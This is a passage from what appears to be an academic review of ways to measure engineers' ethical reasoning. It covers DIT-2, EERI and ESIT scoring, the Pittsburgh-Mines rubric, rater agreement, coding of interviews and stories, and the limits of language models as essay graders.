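People who take a multiple-choice test for course credit don't always read it. Rest's group had seen answer sheets on which respondents had filled in the bubbles to draw Christmas trees. Others choose whatever sounds most impressive. To catch these respondents, the DIT-2 includes a few items that sound learned but mean nothing, such as "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?" A respondent gets 4 penalty points for ranking a nonsense item first, 3 for ranking one second, and so on. The researchers discard all of a person's answers if the total for the test is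 more than 10, so they would exclude someone who ranked a nonsense item first in three dilemmas and got 12 points.

The researchers also check whether people's ratings contradict their rankings. Suppose a respondent ranks the question about laws first but gives two other questions a higher rating. Each of these contradictions counts 4 points because it involves the top rank, for a total of 8. Contradictions involving lower ranks count less. The limit is set high, at 200 points, because honest people change their minds as they go through a list. Other rules remove people who leave out more than six ranks, or who give at least eleven of the twelve items the same rating in two or more dilemmas.

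Rest and colleagues found these limits by trial and error, using fake answer sheets made from random numbers and geometric designs. They wanted rules that would reject every fake but keep most real respondents. The older, stricter rules had excluded 46 of the 200 people in their study, including 58 percent of the ninth graders. The new rules excluded eight people, including 11 percent of the ninth graders. Scores were then more closely related to education, partly because more of the low scorers remained in the sample.

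Strict exclusion rules can distort the results when a class is tested twice. If the rules remove mostly low scorers, and more students hurry through the second test than the first, the class average can rise although nobody's reasoning has changed. Reporting how many people the checks removed each time would let readers see whether this might have happened.

### The P score

P is the percentage of a respondent's ranking points that go to postconventional items. In each dilemma, the four top-ranked items earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, for a total of 10.

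$$P = 100 \times \frac{\text{points given to postconventional items}}{\text{all ranking points}}$$

The EERI has six scenarios, so 60 points are available. A student might rank postconventional items first and second in scenario 1, which earns 4 + 3 = 7 points, and earn the points below for the other answers.

| Scenario | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postconventional points (out of 10) | 7 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 33 |

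Her P score is 100 × 33/60 = 55. Whether that is high depends on the test. In *Comparing First-Year Engineering Student Conceptions of Ethical Decision-Making*, Cimino, Streiner and colleagues (2024) gave the EERI to 425 first-year engineering students in the United States, who averaged 57.5. Another 440 averaged 36.6 on the DIT-2. On the original Defining Issues Test, even graduate and professional students averaged about 54. A researcher who used the DIT-2 one year and the EERI the next could mistake this difference between tests for a large improvement.

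P is easy to understand and to calculate by hand, but it leaves out most of what respondents put on the form. It doesn't use the ratings, and it treats all the items that don't count toward it alike. If a student switches from ranking her own reputation first to ranking a safety standard first, her P score doesn't change.

### The N2 score

Rest's group found a limitation of the P score when they re-examined data from a dental ethics course. About half of the students had shifted from rules towards postconventional considerations, and their P scores rose. The other half had shifted from self-interest and personal loyalties towards rules. Most teachers would call that progress, but it hardly changed those students' P scores.

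Rest and colleagues therefore added a second part, based on the ratings:

$$N2_{\text{raw}} = P + 3 \times \frac{M_{5,6} - M_{2,3}}{SD_{2,3,5,6}}$$

The subscripts are Kohlberg's stages. *M*₅,₆ is the person's average rating of postconventional items, and *M*₂,₃ is the average rating of items about personal interest, including loyalty to family and friends. The difference measures how sharply the person separates the two. *SD* is the standard deviation of the person's ratings of all these items. Dividing by it keeps people from getting a bigger score just because they tend to use the ends of the scale. The ratings half leaves out Stage 4 items, which are about rules. The DIT-2 form uses 1 for "great" importance and 5 for "no" importance, so a researcher has to reverse the ratings first.

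Rest's group multiplied the ratings half of N2 by 3 because its standard deviation was about a third of P's, and they wanted both halves to count equally. This weighting makes sense if P is entered as average points per dilemma, from 0 to 10, but not if it is entered as a percentage. Percentages vary between people by about 15 points, while the fraction in the formula can't get much beyond 2 in either direction. The reported correlations also support using points. P and the ratings half correlated at 0.83, so with equal weights N2 should correlate with P at about 0.96, and the reported figure was 0.95. With P as a percentage, it would have been almost exactly 1.

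Suppose Maya and Ben give identical rankings on the EERI, and each has a P score of 55, or 5.5 points per scenario. Maya rates items about blame and popularity as unimportant, but Ben rates nearly everything as important.

| | Maya | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average P points per scenario | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Average rating, postconventional items | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Average rating, personal-interest items | 2.2 | 3.6 |
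| Standard deviation of these ratings | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Ratings half | 3 × 2.0/1.2 = 5.0 | 3 × 0.6/1.0 = 1.8 |
| Raw total | 10.5 | 7.3 |

Finally, Rest's group stretched and shifted the raw totals so that N2 had the same mean and standard deviation as P in a sample of 1,115 people. This keeps the totals in the same order, so Maya still scores higher.

In four ethics courses with 502 participants, N2 detected the change from before to after the course more clearly than P did, with a *t* statistic of 13.94 against 11.20. (A larger *t* means a change that stands out more from chance variation.) N2 was also slightly more consistent across dilemmas. But the researchers had tried dozens of formulas before N2, and the dental course that suggested the idea was one of the four used to test it, so part of the advantage may come from choosing the best-performing formula after seeing the results. They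 still recommended P for questions specifically about postconventional reasoning. For an engineering course that mainly teaches students to put professional standards ahead of convenience, N2 seems more useful, because P might show no change.

### The two engineering versions

Rest's group expected the test to work better when they replaced the old dilemmas with new ones for the DIT-2. It improved only because of the new scoring and checks. The old dilemmas, which referred to the Vietnam War, did about as well once the researchers analysed them in the same way. Rest and colleagues concluded that the original dilemmas were not special and encouraged others to write dilemmas for particular professions.

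*The Engineering and Science Issues Test (ESIT)* (Borenstein, Drake and colleagues, 2010) describes a test of this kind for science and engineering. For each of six technical dilemmas, people rate twelve considerations and rank four. The paper version had a higher response rate than the electronic one and was more sensitive to the effects of teaching, so switching from paper to screen between two tests may itself change a programme's results.

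*The Development of an Instrument for Assessing Individual Ethical Decision-making* (Zhu, Zoltowski and colleagues, 2014) describes the EERI, a test based on real student design projects. In one scenario, a team has made a soapbox car for children with disabilities. An adult in the back steers, and the child's wheel is a dummy with springs. Just before the first run, a parent asks the team to tell a 14-year-old with a cognitive disability that the wheel works. Respondents say whether they would lie to the child, then rate items such as whether there are rules against lying here, whether the parent would think less of them, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

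Small changes of wording mattered. One item, meant to appeal to self-interest, asked in effect, "What if you could be held responsible?" Students picked it about as often as they picked postconventional items. The researchers changed "held responsible" to "blamed", because taking responsibility can be a principled concern. Another item asked whether some buildings broke the city's code. That was a matter of fact, so they changed the item to ask whether the city should apply its code consistently.

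| | DIT-2 | ESIT | EERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | Five, about society in general | Six, from science and engineering | Six, from student design projects |
| Early testing | 200 people, from ninth grade to graduate school | US students with and without ethics teaching | Over 800 students took the third version |
| Consistency | 0.81 for N2 and 0.74 for P, across dilemmas | | 0.72 to 0.85 within five scenarios, 0.565 in the other |
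| Other evidence | Scores rise steeply with education | No difference by education before teaching | 16 of 72 items fitted poorly |

The consistency figures for the DIT-2 measure how well a person's scores on the five dilemmas agree with one another, while those for the EERI cover ratings within one scenario at a time. The EERI figures therefore give little evidence of whether a student who reasons well about the soapbox car also reasons well about a bridge.

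Odom and Zoltowski (2019), in *Statistical Analysis and Report on Scale Validation Results*, examined this with 1,178 responses from a service-learning programme at Purdue University, where the EERI began. They used factor analysis, which identifies items that people tend to rate high or low together. If the test works as intended, the items in each scenario should fall into three groups, one for each schema. They roughly did after the researchers removed 16 items, nine of them about rules. The trimmed scenarios then scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on a common index of fit, where 0.95 or more is good.

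When the researchers combined all six scenarios, the same index fell to 0.72. Perhaps a student who cares about rules when designing a bridge cares less about them when writing scheduling software for nurses. If so, a single total hides that difference. The analysis used only ratings, so it applies directly to N2 and only indirectly to P. EERI users would benefit from reporting results for each scenario as well as the total, even if they mostly want the total. *The Challenges of Assessing In-the-Moment Ethical Decision-Making*, which covers 178 undergraduates, uses the test to look for change over whole degrees.

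The main evidence for the DIT-2 is that scores rise with education, from an average N2 of about 20 in ninth grade to 53 in graduate and professional school. But Borenstein and colleagues found no significant difference by age or education in ESIT scores before the teaching began. University students may be too similar for a difference to show, or the technical dilemmas may measure something that extra years of general education don't improve.

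### Scores and concept maps

If high scorers understand ethics better, they might have more to say about it. To test this, Cimino and colleagues gave first-year engineering students 15 to 20 minutes to draw a concept map, a diagram of ideas joined by labelled links, on the theme of "ethical decision-making". They scored the 225 usable maps by counting the ideas, levels and cross-links, and also had trained raters judge how comprehensive, organised and correct the maps were.

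The average map had 16 ideas but fewer than two cross-links, so students could list words like "honesty" and "safety" without showing how they are related. Map totals were barely correlated with test scores, with correlations from −0.18 to 0.10 across both tests and both ways of scoring the maps.

This evidence is limited. Only 65 students had both a map and an EERI score, which is enough to rule out a strong correlation but not a modest one of, say, 0.3. The DIT-2 comparison is even less reliable, because it is based on a reported 54 students with both a map and a DIT-2 score, yet the only university that used both collected just 34 maps. Drawing a map is also a different task from taking either test. A student may be good at weighing a parent's request to lie to a child but poor at drawing a diagram of ethics in general. The study also took place during the pandemic, when students were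 less engaged than usual.

Still, a programme that uses the EERI as its only measure should not assume that students whose scores rise can explain the ideas behind their choices.

### Judging arguments on both sides

The German psychologist Georg Lind noticed in the 1970s that the gap between people's ratings of high-stage and low-stage arguments grew from high school to college. Rest's group credits him with the insight behind N2. But Lind thought the Defining Issues Test mostly measured political attitudes, and he built a different test, now called the Moral Competence Test.

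Respondents to Lind's test decide what they think about a dilemma, then rate arguments for and against their own view. The arguments on each side range from crude to sophisticated. Lind wanted to know whether people judge an argument by its quality even when they dislike its conclusion. An engineer who wants to hold back the skin-lesion tool should still see that "patients wait four months for a dermatologist" is a better argument for release than "marketing has already booked the launch event".

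The C score is the percentage of the variation in someone's ratings that comes from the quality of the arguments. A shortened test with four arguments, each rated from −4 to 4, shows how the score works.

| Argument | Anna | Bilal | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, on own side | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Poor, on own side | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Good, on other side | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Poor, on other side | −1 | −1 | −2 |
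| C | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Anna rates arguments only by their quality, Bilal only by which side they support, and Chloe gives equal weight to both. The score doesn't depend on whether someone prefers good or poor arguments, so a person who consistently preferred the poor ones would also get 100.

This is probably closer than P to what a team needs when it disagrees about releasing a product, because people who can recognise a good objection are easier to reason with. Rest and colleagues tried Lind's calculation on answers to the Defining Issues Test and found it no better than P. But this was a weak trial of Lind's own test, because the items in the Defining Issues Test are not arguments for and against the respondent's decision.

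Lind warned against using the test to diagnose individuals. One reason for caution is that chance can affect a person's score. If Anna had been in a worse mood and given the good opposing argument 1 instead of 3, her score would have dropped from 100 to 82. The real test has more arguments, so a single answer matters less, but chance errors are still a problem for individual scores, as with the EERI. Using C to choose between job applicants would also give them a reason to fake open-mindedness.

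### Agreeing with statements about AI

Some newer questionnaires are about AI but contain no dilemmas. *Measuring attitudes toward responsible AI in engineering* (Mirsch, Knoth and colleagues, 2026) presents the RAISE scale, which asks engineers to report their own attitudes on 15 items. It is one of the few instruments here that its developers tested on working engineers, in a sample of 235 engineering students and professionals in Germany.

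The researchers began with a scale that others had made for students and wrote 54 items on fairness, transparency, avoiding harm, privacy and responsibility. Two panels of experts cut these to 37. After further testing, the final scale has separate sections for avoiding harm, transparency and privacy, but not for fairness or responsibility. This makes it awkward to use with a case like the skin-lesion tool, which raises both of those issues.

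RAISE is quick, and its items measured the same attitudes across the demographic groups that the researchers compared. It could show whether engineers who finish a course on responsible AI think privacy matters more than they did before. But it is easy to agree with a principle. All three engineers who voted against the skin-lesion tool could strongly agree that AI should do no harm, including the one who was worried about her career. A respondent can also give privacy, transparency and safety the highest rating, while someone who ranks them has to put one below another. Attitude scores also don't measure what people know. Testing that would require questions with right answers, for example about which uses of AI the law prohibits.

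### Is a higher score better reasoning?

Calling a rise in P or N2 an improvement assumes that Kohlberg put the kinds of reasoning in the right order. In 1982, Gilligan argued that he had treated one moral outlook, concerned with justice and rights, as the whole of moral maturity. She argued that he had undervalued care for particular people, an outlook she associated with women.

Cimino and colleagues found that female first-year engineers scored higher than male ones on both the DIT-2 and the EERI, and earlier research on the DIT-2 had found the same. These results answer the charge that the tests are biased against women, since women should score lower if they were, but they don't answer the objection about care. In the famine dilemma, the question about a loving father's natural feelings looks like a personal-interest item, which puts love for one's children in the same group as fear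 of getting caught. A respondent who thinks Mustaq's duty to his children matters most would get no P points for that item and would lose N2 points for rating it highly.

Rest's group replied by distinguishing two parts of morality. Macromorality, as they called it, concerns laws, institutions and cooperation between strangers, where impartiality is a virtue. Micromorality concerns face-to-face relationships, where people rightly value loyalty and devotion. They claimed only that their approach explains macromorality. This defence is reasonable for most decisions about releasing AI products, since engineers rarely meet the patients, drivers or job applicants their systems affect. It is less convincing when an engineer has to decide whether to report a struggling colleague who has hidden a failed test. It also fits the famine dilemma rather badly, since that dilemma is about a father and his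 hungry family.

Critics also say the order is Western. Clancy and Zhu, in *Exploring the relations between ethical reasoning and moral intuitions*, note that most research of this kind used American students, and that people in many other cultures have a broader idea of morality that includes loyalty and respect for authority. Students from outside the United States tend to score lower on these tests. One explanation is language, and Borenstein and colleagues found a difference between native and non-native English speakers, but Clancy's earlier work pointed to culture instead.

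Clancy and Zhu gave the ESIT and a questionnaire about moral intuitions to 99 engineering students in Shanghai, none of them American and most with excellent English. Students who put more emphasis on care and fairness got higher ESIT scores, as in the United States. This supports the neo-Kohlbergian side because it suggests that the test rewards similar concerns in both countries and that postconventional reasoning is not opposed to care. But "care" in that questionnaire mostly means concern about suffering, which is not quite what Gilligan meant by it.

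After a course on global engineering ethics, the same students had higher ESIT scores and also cared more about loyalty, which is an odd combination if Kohlberg's order is right. The scores alone can't show whether the students had learned to reason better or had learned the style of reasoning the test rewards.

Rest's group widened the postconventional category beyond Rawls, but the list of items limits how much this helps. A respondent who thinks mainly about what a good teacher, daughter or engineer owes to others can still only pick from the twelve questions provided. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Confucian role ethics might suit teamwork better than the theory behind their own test.

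They also doubt that engineers who put universal values above rules are always more advanced. Safety standards often exist because something once collapsed or caught fire, and an engineer who follows one without appealing to justice may be doing exactly what she should. On the skin-lesion team, the engineer who cited the company's release procedure would earn no P points for doing so, even though the procedure protects patients with darker skin.

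Researchers can partly address this problem by reporting the share of ranking points that went to each of the three schemas. If a class's P score rises from 40 to 50, those ten points may have come from self-interest or from rules. Nearly everyone would call a shift away from self-interest progress, but if the points came from rules, a teacher of safety engineering might want to know which rules the students had stopped caring about.

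## Scoring written answers and interviews

When people answer in their own words, a researcher can see which facts they used, whom they thought about, what alternatives they found and how they justified their choice. In Trees, a case written for engineering students, a highway engineer must decide whether to cut down old trees to reduce traffic accidents, although environmentalists object. Shuman, Sindelar and colleagues (2004), in *Can Our Students Recognize and Resolve Ethical Dilemmas?*, found that a number of students wrote only about safety and ignored the environment. A ranking test might not have revealed this, because an item about the trees would have reminded students of the environment.

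People who score written answers and interviews often disagree. Researchers either grade each answer for quality or code it, which means labelling its ideas without judging how good they are.

### The Pittsburgh-Mines rubric

A rubric is a scoring guide that describes answers at each level of quality. A holistic rubric gives one score for the whole answer, while an analytic rubric scores each part separately. *The Pittsburgh-Mines (P-M) Engineering Ethics Assessment Rubric* (Shuman, Besterfield-Sacre and colleagues, 2003) presents an analytic rubric for engineering dilemmas, with five components and five levels. A team of nine from engineering, philosophy and bioethics worked out the components by reading and discussing real student answers.

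| Component | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Misses the problem or only hints at it | Sees the obvious dilemma | Frames the key dilemmas clearly |
| Information | Gets facts wrong or ignores relevant ones | Explains which facts matter, notes that some are missing, names most key people | Explains why the missing facts matter and includes people affected indirectly |
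| Analysis | None, or defers to authority without explanation | Applies a rule with reasons and notes possible conflicts | Uses ethical concepts correctly, compares similar cases, weighs the risks of each option |
| Perspective | Wanders | Acknowledges several points of view but favours one | Sees the whole situation and what follows from each point of view |
| Resolution | None, or a dishonest one | Feasible, with some awareness of consequences | Argues clearly, considers all the main stakeholders, finds a creative middle ground |

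Shuman, Olds and Besterfield-Sacre explain in *Ethics Assessment Rubrics* that the rater picks the description that best fits the answer. The score for the case is the average of the five scores.

Here is an invented weak answer to the skin-lesion scenario:

> We should wait. The tool is not accurate enough yet, and patient safety always comes first. The code of ethics says engineers have to protect the public. I would tell the product manager that it isn't ready.

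And here is a stronger one:

> The question is whether patients with darker skin should carry more of the risk so that everyone is seen sooner. The tool misses 21 in 100 of their dangerous lesions and 7 in 100 on lighter skin, and staff who trust it may stop looking for themselves. But waiting isn't safe either, because some of the people in the four-month queue have cancer. I don't know how many lesions staff catch on darker skin without the tool. If they catch fewer than 79 in 100, patients with darker skin would gain from the tool too. I'd wait until we know, and ask the clinics for their records this week. If the team starts on Monday anyway, staff should see both miss rates and keep referring anything that worries them.

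For recognition, the weak answer gets 2 because the writer sees that the tool makes mistakes but not that they fall mainly on one group or that delay also harms people. The strong answer gets 5. For information, the weak answer gets 1 because it ignores the unequal error rates and the four-month wait. The strong answer includes both and identifies the most important missing fact, but it gets 4 because it leaves out the storage of the photographs and the patients who drop down the dermatologist's list.

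The weak answer gets 2 for analysis, perspective and resolution, and the strong answer gets 4 for each. For analysis, the weak answer cites a rule without explaining what it requires when waiting is also dangerous. A stricter rater might give the strong answer 3 here because it never names the principle it relies on. For perspective, the weak answer has one point of view, while the strong one covers both groups of patients and the staff. For resolution, the weak answer only states a decision, while the strong one includes what would change the decision and how to limit the harm if the team overrules it. The overall averages are 1.8 and 4.2, even though both writers would wait.

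Some of the rubric's level descriptions would cause problems in a repeated test. To reach the top level for analysis, students have to cite similar cases, so a student who has just studied the Volkswagen scandal might score higher without weighing the evidence any better. The top level for resolution requires a "win-win" solution, and some dilemmas don't have one. The skin-lesion scenario has only two options, so anyone using the rubric with it should rewrite that level.

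Shuman and colleagues used the rubric with 120 students, from freshmen to graduate students. The average score was 2.41. Students did best on recognition (2.73) and worst on resolution (2.15). A teacher can learn more from these separate scores than from a total.

### Agreement between raters

To test the rubric, two raters scored about 160 case analyses by 39 students in an ethics-related course. Cronbach's alpha, calculated by treating the raters as test items, ranged from 0.74 to 0.90 across cases. Alpha can be high even if one rater always scores a level lower than the other, so Shuman and colleagues also compared the raters' score levels and found no significant difference in 16 of 20 comparisons. These are good results for essays, but they come from only two trained raters, and a single grader scored all 120 students in the later study.

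When raters sort answers into categories, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. For example, two raters might read 100 answers to the skin-lesion scenario and note whether each one discusses the unequal error rates.

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Rater A: no | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

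They agree on 80 answers. But if each had said yes to half the answers at random, they would have agreed on about 50 anyway. Kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60, so the raters got 60 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Now suppose they look for something rarer, such as a mention of patients who drop down the dermatologist's list. Each rater finds it in 10 answers, but they both find it in only two. They still agree on 84 answers, mostly because both say no, but they would agree on 82 by chance. Kappa is only 0.11. A researcher who reported "84 percent agreement" would hide how rarely the raters find the mention in the same answers.

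For scores on a scale, quadratic weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. If two raters give an answer 1 and 5, their disagreement counts 16 times as much as if they had given it 3 and 4.

Even experts can find scoring hard. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) reports that, after several rounds of practice, experts rating conflict resolution and project management in conversations agreed with kappas of 0.45 to 0.64. Having respondents choose a set answer and write only their reason for it can make scoring easier. *Can students' reasons for choosing set answers to ethical vignettes be reliably rated?* describes a health care test of this kind, in which seven raters twice classified ten people's reasons on nine vignettes. Repeating the ratings lets researchers distinguish disagreement between raters from inconsistency within one rater.

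High agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias. If both raters know that an answer was written at the end of an ethics course, both may expect it to be better and read it more generously. Shuman and colleagues typed up the answers to hide students' handwriting and identities, but the first-day answers were all about one pair of cases and the end-of-term answers were all about another, so anyone who knew the design could tell them apart. The average score rose by 0.47 of a level, and some of that rise could come from the raters' expectations. It is less likely that the end-of-term cases were easier, since the later group of 120 students found one of them, Trees, no easier than the first-day cases, though that group didn't take the other end-of-term case.

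A safer design has each half of the class start with a different pair of cases. Before scoring, someone removes dates and phrases such as "as we discussed in class" and shuffles all the answers together. In a study lasting several years, researchers should also keep the early answers and score everything at the end, because raters who score each batch as it arrives may become stricter or more lenient between batches.

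### Coding by principles or by themes

Some researchers want to know which ethical ideas people use rather than how well they use them. One framework for this is reflexive principlism, which Beever and Brightman adapted from biomedical ethics. It has four principles. In the skin-lesion case, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) concerns missed cancers, beneficence (doing good) concerns faster triage, autonomy concerns patients' say over their photographs, and justice concerns the unequal error rates.

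The framework also describes how people use the principles. Specification means making a general principle concrete enough to act on, for example by turning "avoid harm" into "don't release the tool until it catches more than the staff do". Balancing means settling a conflict between principles in a particular case. Justification means checking that the whole argument is coherent and complete.

Claussen, Stepback and colleagues (2024), in *Using Reflexive Principlism to Investigate Longitudinal Changes*, used these categories to code interviews with 33 students in their first and fourth years of engineering at three US universities. They marked each principle or process as present, emerging or absent. One student said he wanted to be "cutting edge" and that it would be cool if his work benefited someone. The researchers coded beneficence as emerging because he mentioned it only briefly, after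 talking about innovation.

The questions affect what coders can find. Claussen and colleagues asked students about a time when someone didn't get a fair reward for their efforts, and many of the students' comments on justice were about sharing work and credit in a team. Justification was hard to code because the scenarios in the interviews were multiple-choice, and students came up with their reasons after choosing. A low count for justice or justification therefore doesn't mean students can't reason about justice or justify their choices.

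To code by themes, researchers read the interviews without a fixed list of themes, note ideas that recur and gradually agree on names for them. Claussen and colleagues tried this first. Four researchers each read some of the interview pairs and drafted themes, but their drafts differed too much to combine. The team switched to reflexive principlism after noticing that students seemed to have become more specific and better at balancing principles.

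Scoring answers against a fixed set of principles lets a researcher compare the same categories across people, years and universities. Themes drawn from the interviews are better for discovering ideas that a framework leaves out, such as an engineer's worry that nobody on a large team feels responsible. But if researchers derive one set of themes from the first interviews and another from the last, the sets may differ only because the researchers read the interviews differently. To compare the first and last interviews, they need to apply one list of themes to both.

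Claussen and colleagues read each student's two interviews together, so they knew which came first. They were also looking for changes they had already noticed informally. This makes their later finding, that more students balanced principles in the fourth year, somewhat less convincing. Hiding the year would have been difficult because fourth-year students talk about internships and graduation, but coders could have worked from separate passages with those details removed.

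### Ethics in students' science fiction

Researchers can also code stories. Kiani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of Justice and Ethics of Care*, studied 19 students in a required technology ethics course at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. Each student wrote three speculative stories of about 1,000 words, set in plausible technological futures. Students could not use AI for the first story, about facial recognition. They could use it freely for the second, about humanoid robots. For the third, about AI and jobs, they could use it after an in-class lesson on writing with ChatGPT.

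ChatGPT picked out five themes from each story. A researcher read the story, found passages that matched the themes, and then coded the themes for six principles of justice, such as universal rules, and six of care, such as vulnerability. On a sample of stories, two coders agreed on 93 to 97 percent of decisions, with kappas from 0.74 to 0.88. Given those kappas, chance alone would have produced agreement on roughly 70 percent of decisions.

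Students spent less time on the second and third stories but were about as satisfied with them. They used fewer distinct justice principles when they could use AI freely, and more again after the lesson. The third stories also contained a wider range of care principles than the first. By Kiani and colleagues' count, justice principles made up 55 percent of the codes without AI, 59 percent with free use and 52 percent after the lesson. They conclude that care became more prominent and justice less so once students could use AI, but justice's share was highest with free use, where they say care peaked.

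Even without that conflict, the study couldn't show how AI affected students' reasoning, because the topic also changed each time. A story about humanoid robots invites thoughts about emotions and relationships no matter who writes it. Kiani and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to show cause and effect.

Fiction lets students choose their own dilemma, and it may bring out worries that a test writer never considered. But a story doesn't have to include a decision or an argument for one. The researchers coded a principle as present whether people in the story followed or violated it, so the counts measure which principles students wrote about, not how well they reasoned.

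### When AI writes the answer

Many of the robot stories had nearly identical plots. One student admitted, "The story was mostly written by ChatGPT", and another had pasted an earlier story into ChatGPT and asked for a new one. In these cases, the researchers were partly coding ChatGPT's ideas about ethics.

The same can happen with any answer that people write unsupervised. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Freeman in which 88 percent of UK undergraduates had used generative AI in preparing assessed work. A student can paste the skin-lesion scenario into a chatbot and get an answer that covers all five components of the Pittsburgh-Mines rubric. If she wrote her first answer alone and her second with a chatbot, her score could rise from 2 to 4 even though her own reasoning hadn't changed.

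A test that let engineers use AI, as they do at work, would measure how well they reason with a particular tool. An employer may well want to know that, but the tools change quickly, so a comparison over two years would mix the person's progress with changes in the tool.

Supervised writing is the simplest solution, but the supervision has to be the same each time because it can affect scores. In the study of 120 students, the undergraduates wrote with someone in the room to answer questions, while the graduate students wrote whenever they liked. The graduate students scored lower, 2.23 compared with 2.43, and Shuman and colleagues suspect the setting was the reason.

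If people have to write at home, a ten-minute conversation afterwards can recover some of the lost information. The interviewer puts the text away and asks for the main reason in the respondent's own words. Then she changes a fact, for example by supposing that staff already catch 90 in 100 lesions on darker skin. Someone who understands the argument for waiting will see that this strengthens it, while someone who only copied the argument may not know how the new figure affects it. The interviewer can also ask what the respondent considered and rejected.

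This can show whether respondents understand an answer and can apply it to a new situation, but not whether they would have thought of it themselves. Someone who has carefully read a chatbot's list of stakeholders can discuss it well.

### Language models as graders

Grading hundreds of essays is slow, so researchers have begun to use language models to do it. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, a language model agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but the experts agreed only moderately, so it doesn't show that the model was usually right.

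Results for university coursework are less favourable. Corsi and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mark 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities, without showing them any marked examples. The highest agreement with the human marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. Each assignment had only one human mark, so some of the disagreement may be human error. In earlier research on a UK psychology degree, correlations between two human markers on compulsory units ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The best single model's correlation with the human marks was within that range at Cambridge (0.67) and just below it at the other two universities.

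All three models also gave few high or low marks. When human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only about 3. The models marked assignments that had earned less than 50 nearly 12 points too high, and first-class work about 12 points too low. Corsi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wetzler and colleagues that found the same pattern in undergraduate psychology essays. If models understate progress over time to the same degree, a class that improved by 10 points might appear to have improved by about 3.

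Using several models didn't solve the problem, because they made similar mistakes. All three erred in the same direction on 63 percent of assignments, whereas Corsi and colleagues would expect 19 percent if the errors were independent. Giving the models the university's full rubric didn't improve accuracy either. Each model gave nearly the same marks when it scored an assignment again, so its scores were reliable but not very valid.

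Models may also agree with one another about ethics more than people do. In *Advancing Automated Ethical Profiling in SE*, Migliarini, Memon and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models and three ethicists to judge 30 everyday actions. All 16 models approved of handing a found wallet to the police, but only two of the three ethicists did. The respondents first chose an ethical theory and judged the action by it, which may explain this odd result. The study tested the models' own judgments, not their grading, but it is a reason not to treat agreement among several models as a substitute for human raters.

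A short scale probably helps a model score answers as people would. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that models agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5, which is close to the five levels of the Pittsburgh-Mines rubric. A researcher who uses a model should still have people score a sample from each year and compare the two sets of scores, including those for the best and worst answers. The same version of the model should score all the years, because an update between tests could raise or lower everyone's scores.

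### Do rubrics reward good writing?

A common objection to written tests is that they favour people who write well. A thin argument in fluent prose may impress raters more than careful reasoning in clumsy English. If students write more essays during their degree, their scores might rise even if their reasoning doesn't improve. The Pittsburgh-Mines rubric has no component for style, but raters can still reward it unintentionally.

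The best way to separate the effects of writing and ideas on a score is to change the writing and keep the ideas. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, did this with 545 short answers to a scenario test of personal and professional skills, including ethical responsibility. Their scoring system uses a language model to detect specified features, such as a suggestion for resolving a conflict, and a statistical formula to turn these into a score from 1 to 5. They had developed the system using more than 26,000 answers that people had already rated.

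Spelling mistakes hardly affected the scores until about a third of the characters were wrong. Repeating the whole answer lowered the score slightly. The average score rose from 2.89 for the simplest versions of the answers to 3.22 for the most complex, although one answer got 4.6 both at roughly a twelfth-grade reading level and when rewritten at a second-grade level. Adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the average from 3.11 to 3.28. These effects are small, but a course could produce a similar gain by teaching students the expected phrases. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test, so an independent replication would be valuable.

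Corsi and colleagues found a stronger link with writing style when they asked models only for an overall mark. Features such as vocabulary, sentence structure and length, together with the university, explained 38.5 percent of the variation in the models' combined marks and 11.1 percent in the human marks. More complex sentences were associated with higher marks from the models but not from people. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because students who write complex sentences may also have better ideas. Still, it suggests that a model told to look for particular ideas is less likely to reward style than one asked for an overall mark.

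The quality of the writing can also affect human raters' scores. Walsh and Ivan cite earlier research in which people gave quite different scores to texts with and without spelling errors. Researchers can correct the spelling before scoring, or let respondents answer in notes. They can also test their raters by preparing plain and polished versions of about 30 answers and giving each rater only one version of each answer. A polished version of the weak skin-lesion answer might describe engineers as stewards of public trust, but it would still ignore the four-month wait and should get the same score of 1 for information.

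## Testing whether people notice an ethical problem

An engineer can write an excellent answer about unequal error rates and still approve a product without checking them. Most of the tests described so far would miss this because their scenarios state the problem. Tests of ethical sensitivity are designed to measure whether people notice the problem and realise whom it affects. The scenario therefore has to include the problem without pointing it out, which is difficult.

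### What gives the problem away

*Discerning What Matters* (2025), a study of moral reasoning in language models, lists five ways that written scenarios point readers to the ethical problem. Writers keep only the morally relevant details, use loaded verbs such as "steal" or "lie", frame the story as a dilemma that usually ends with a choice, and cut anything eye-catching but irrelevant, such as the weather. Readers also assume that every remaining detail is there for a reason.

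The skin-lesion scenario does nearly all of this. It compares the tool's performance on only two groups, and that comparison is the unfair one. A version that tests noticing could bury the same figures in an ordinary release note:

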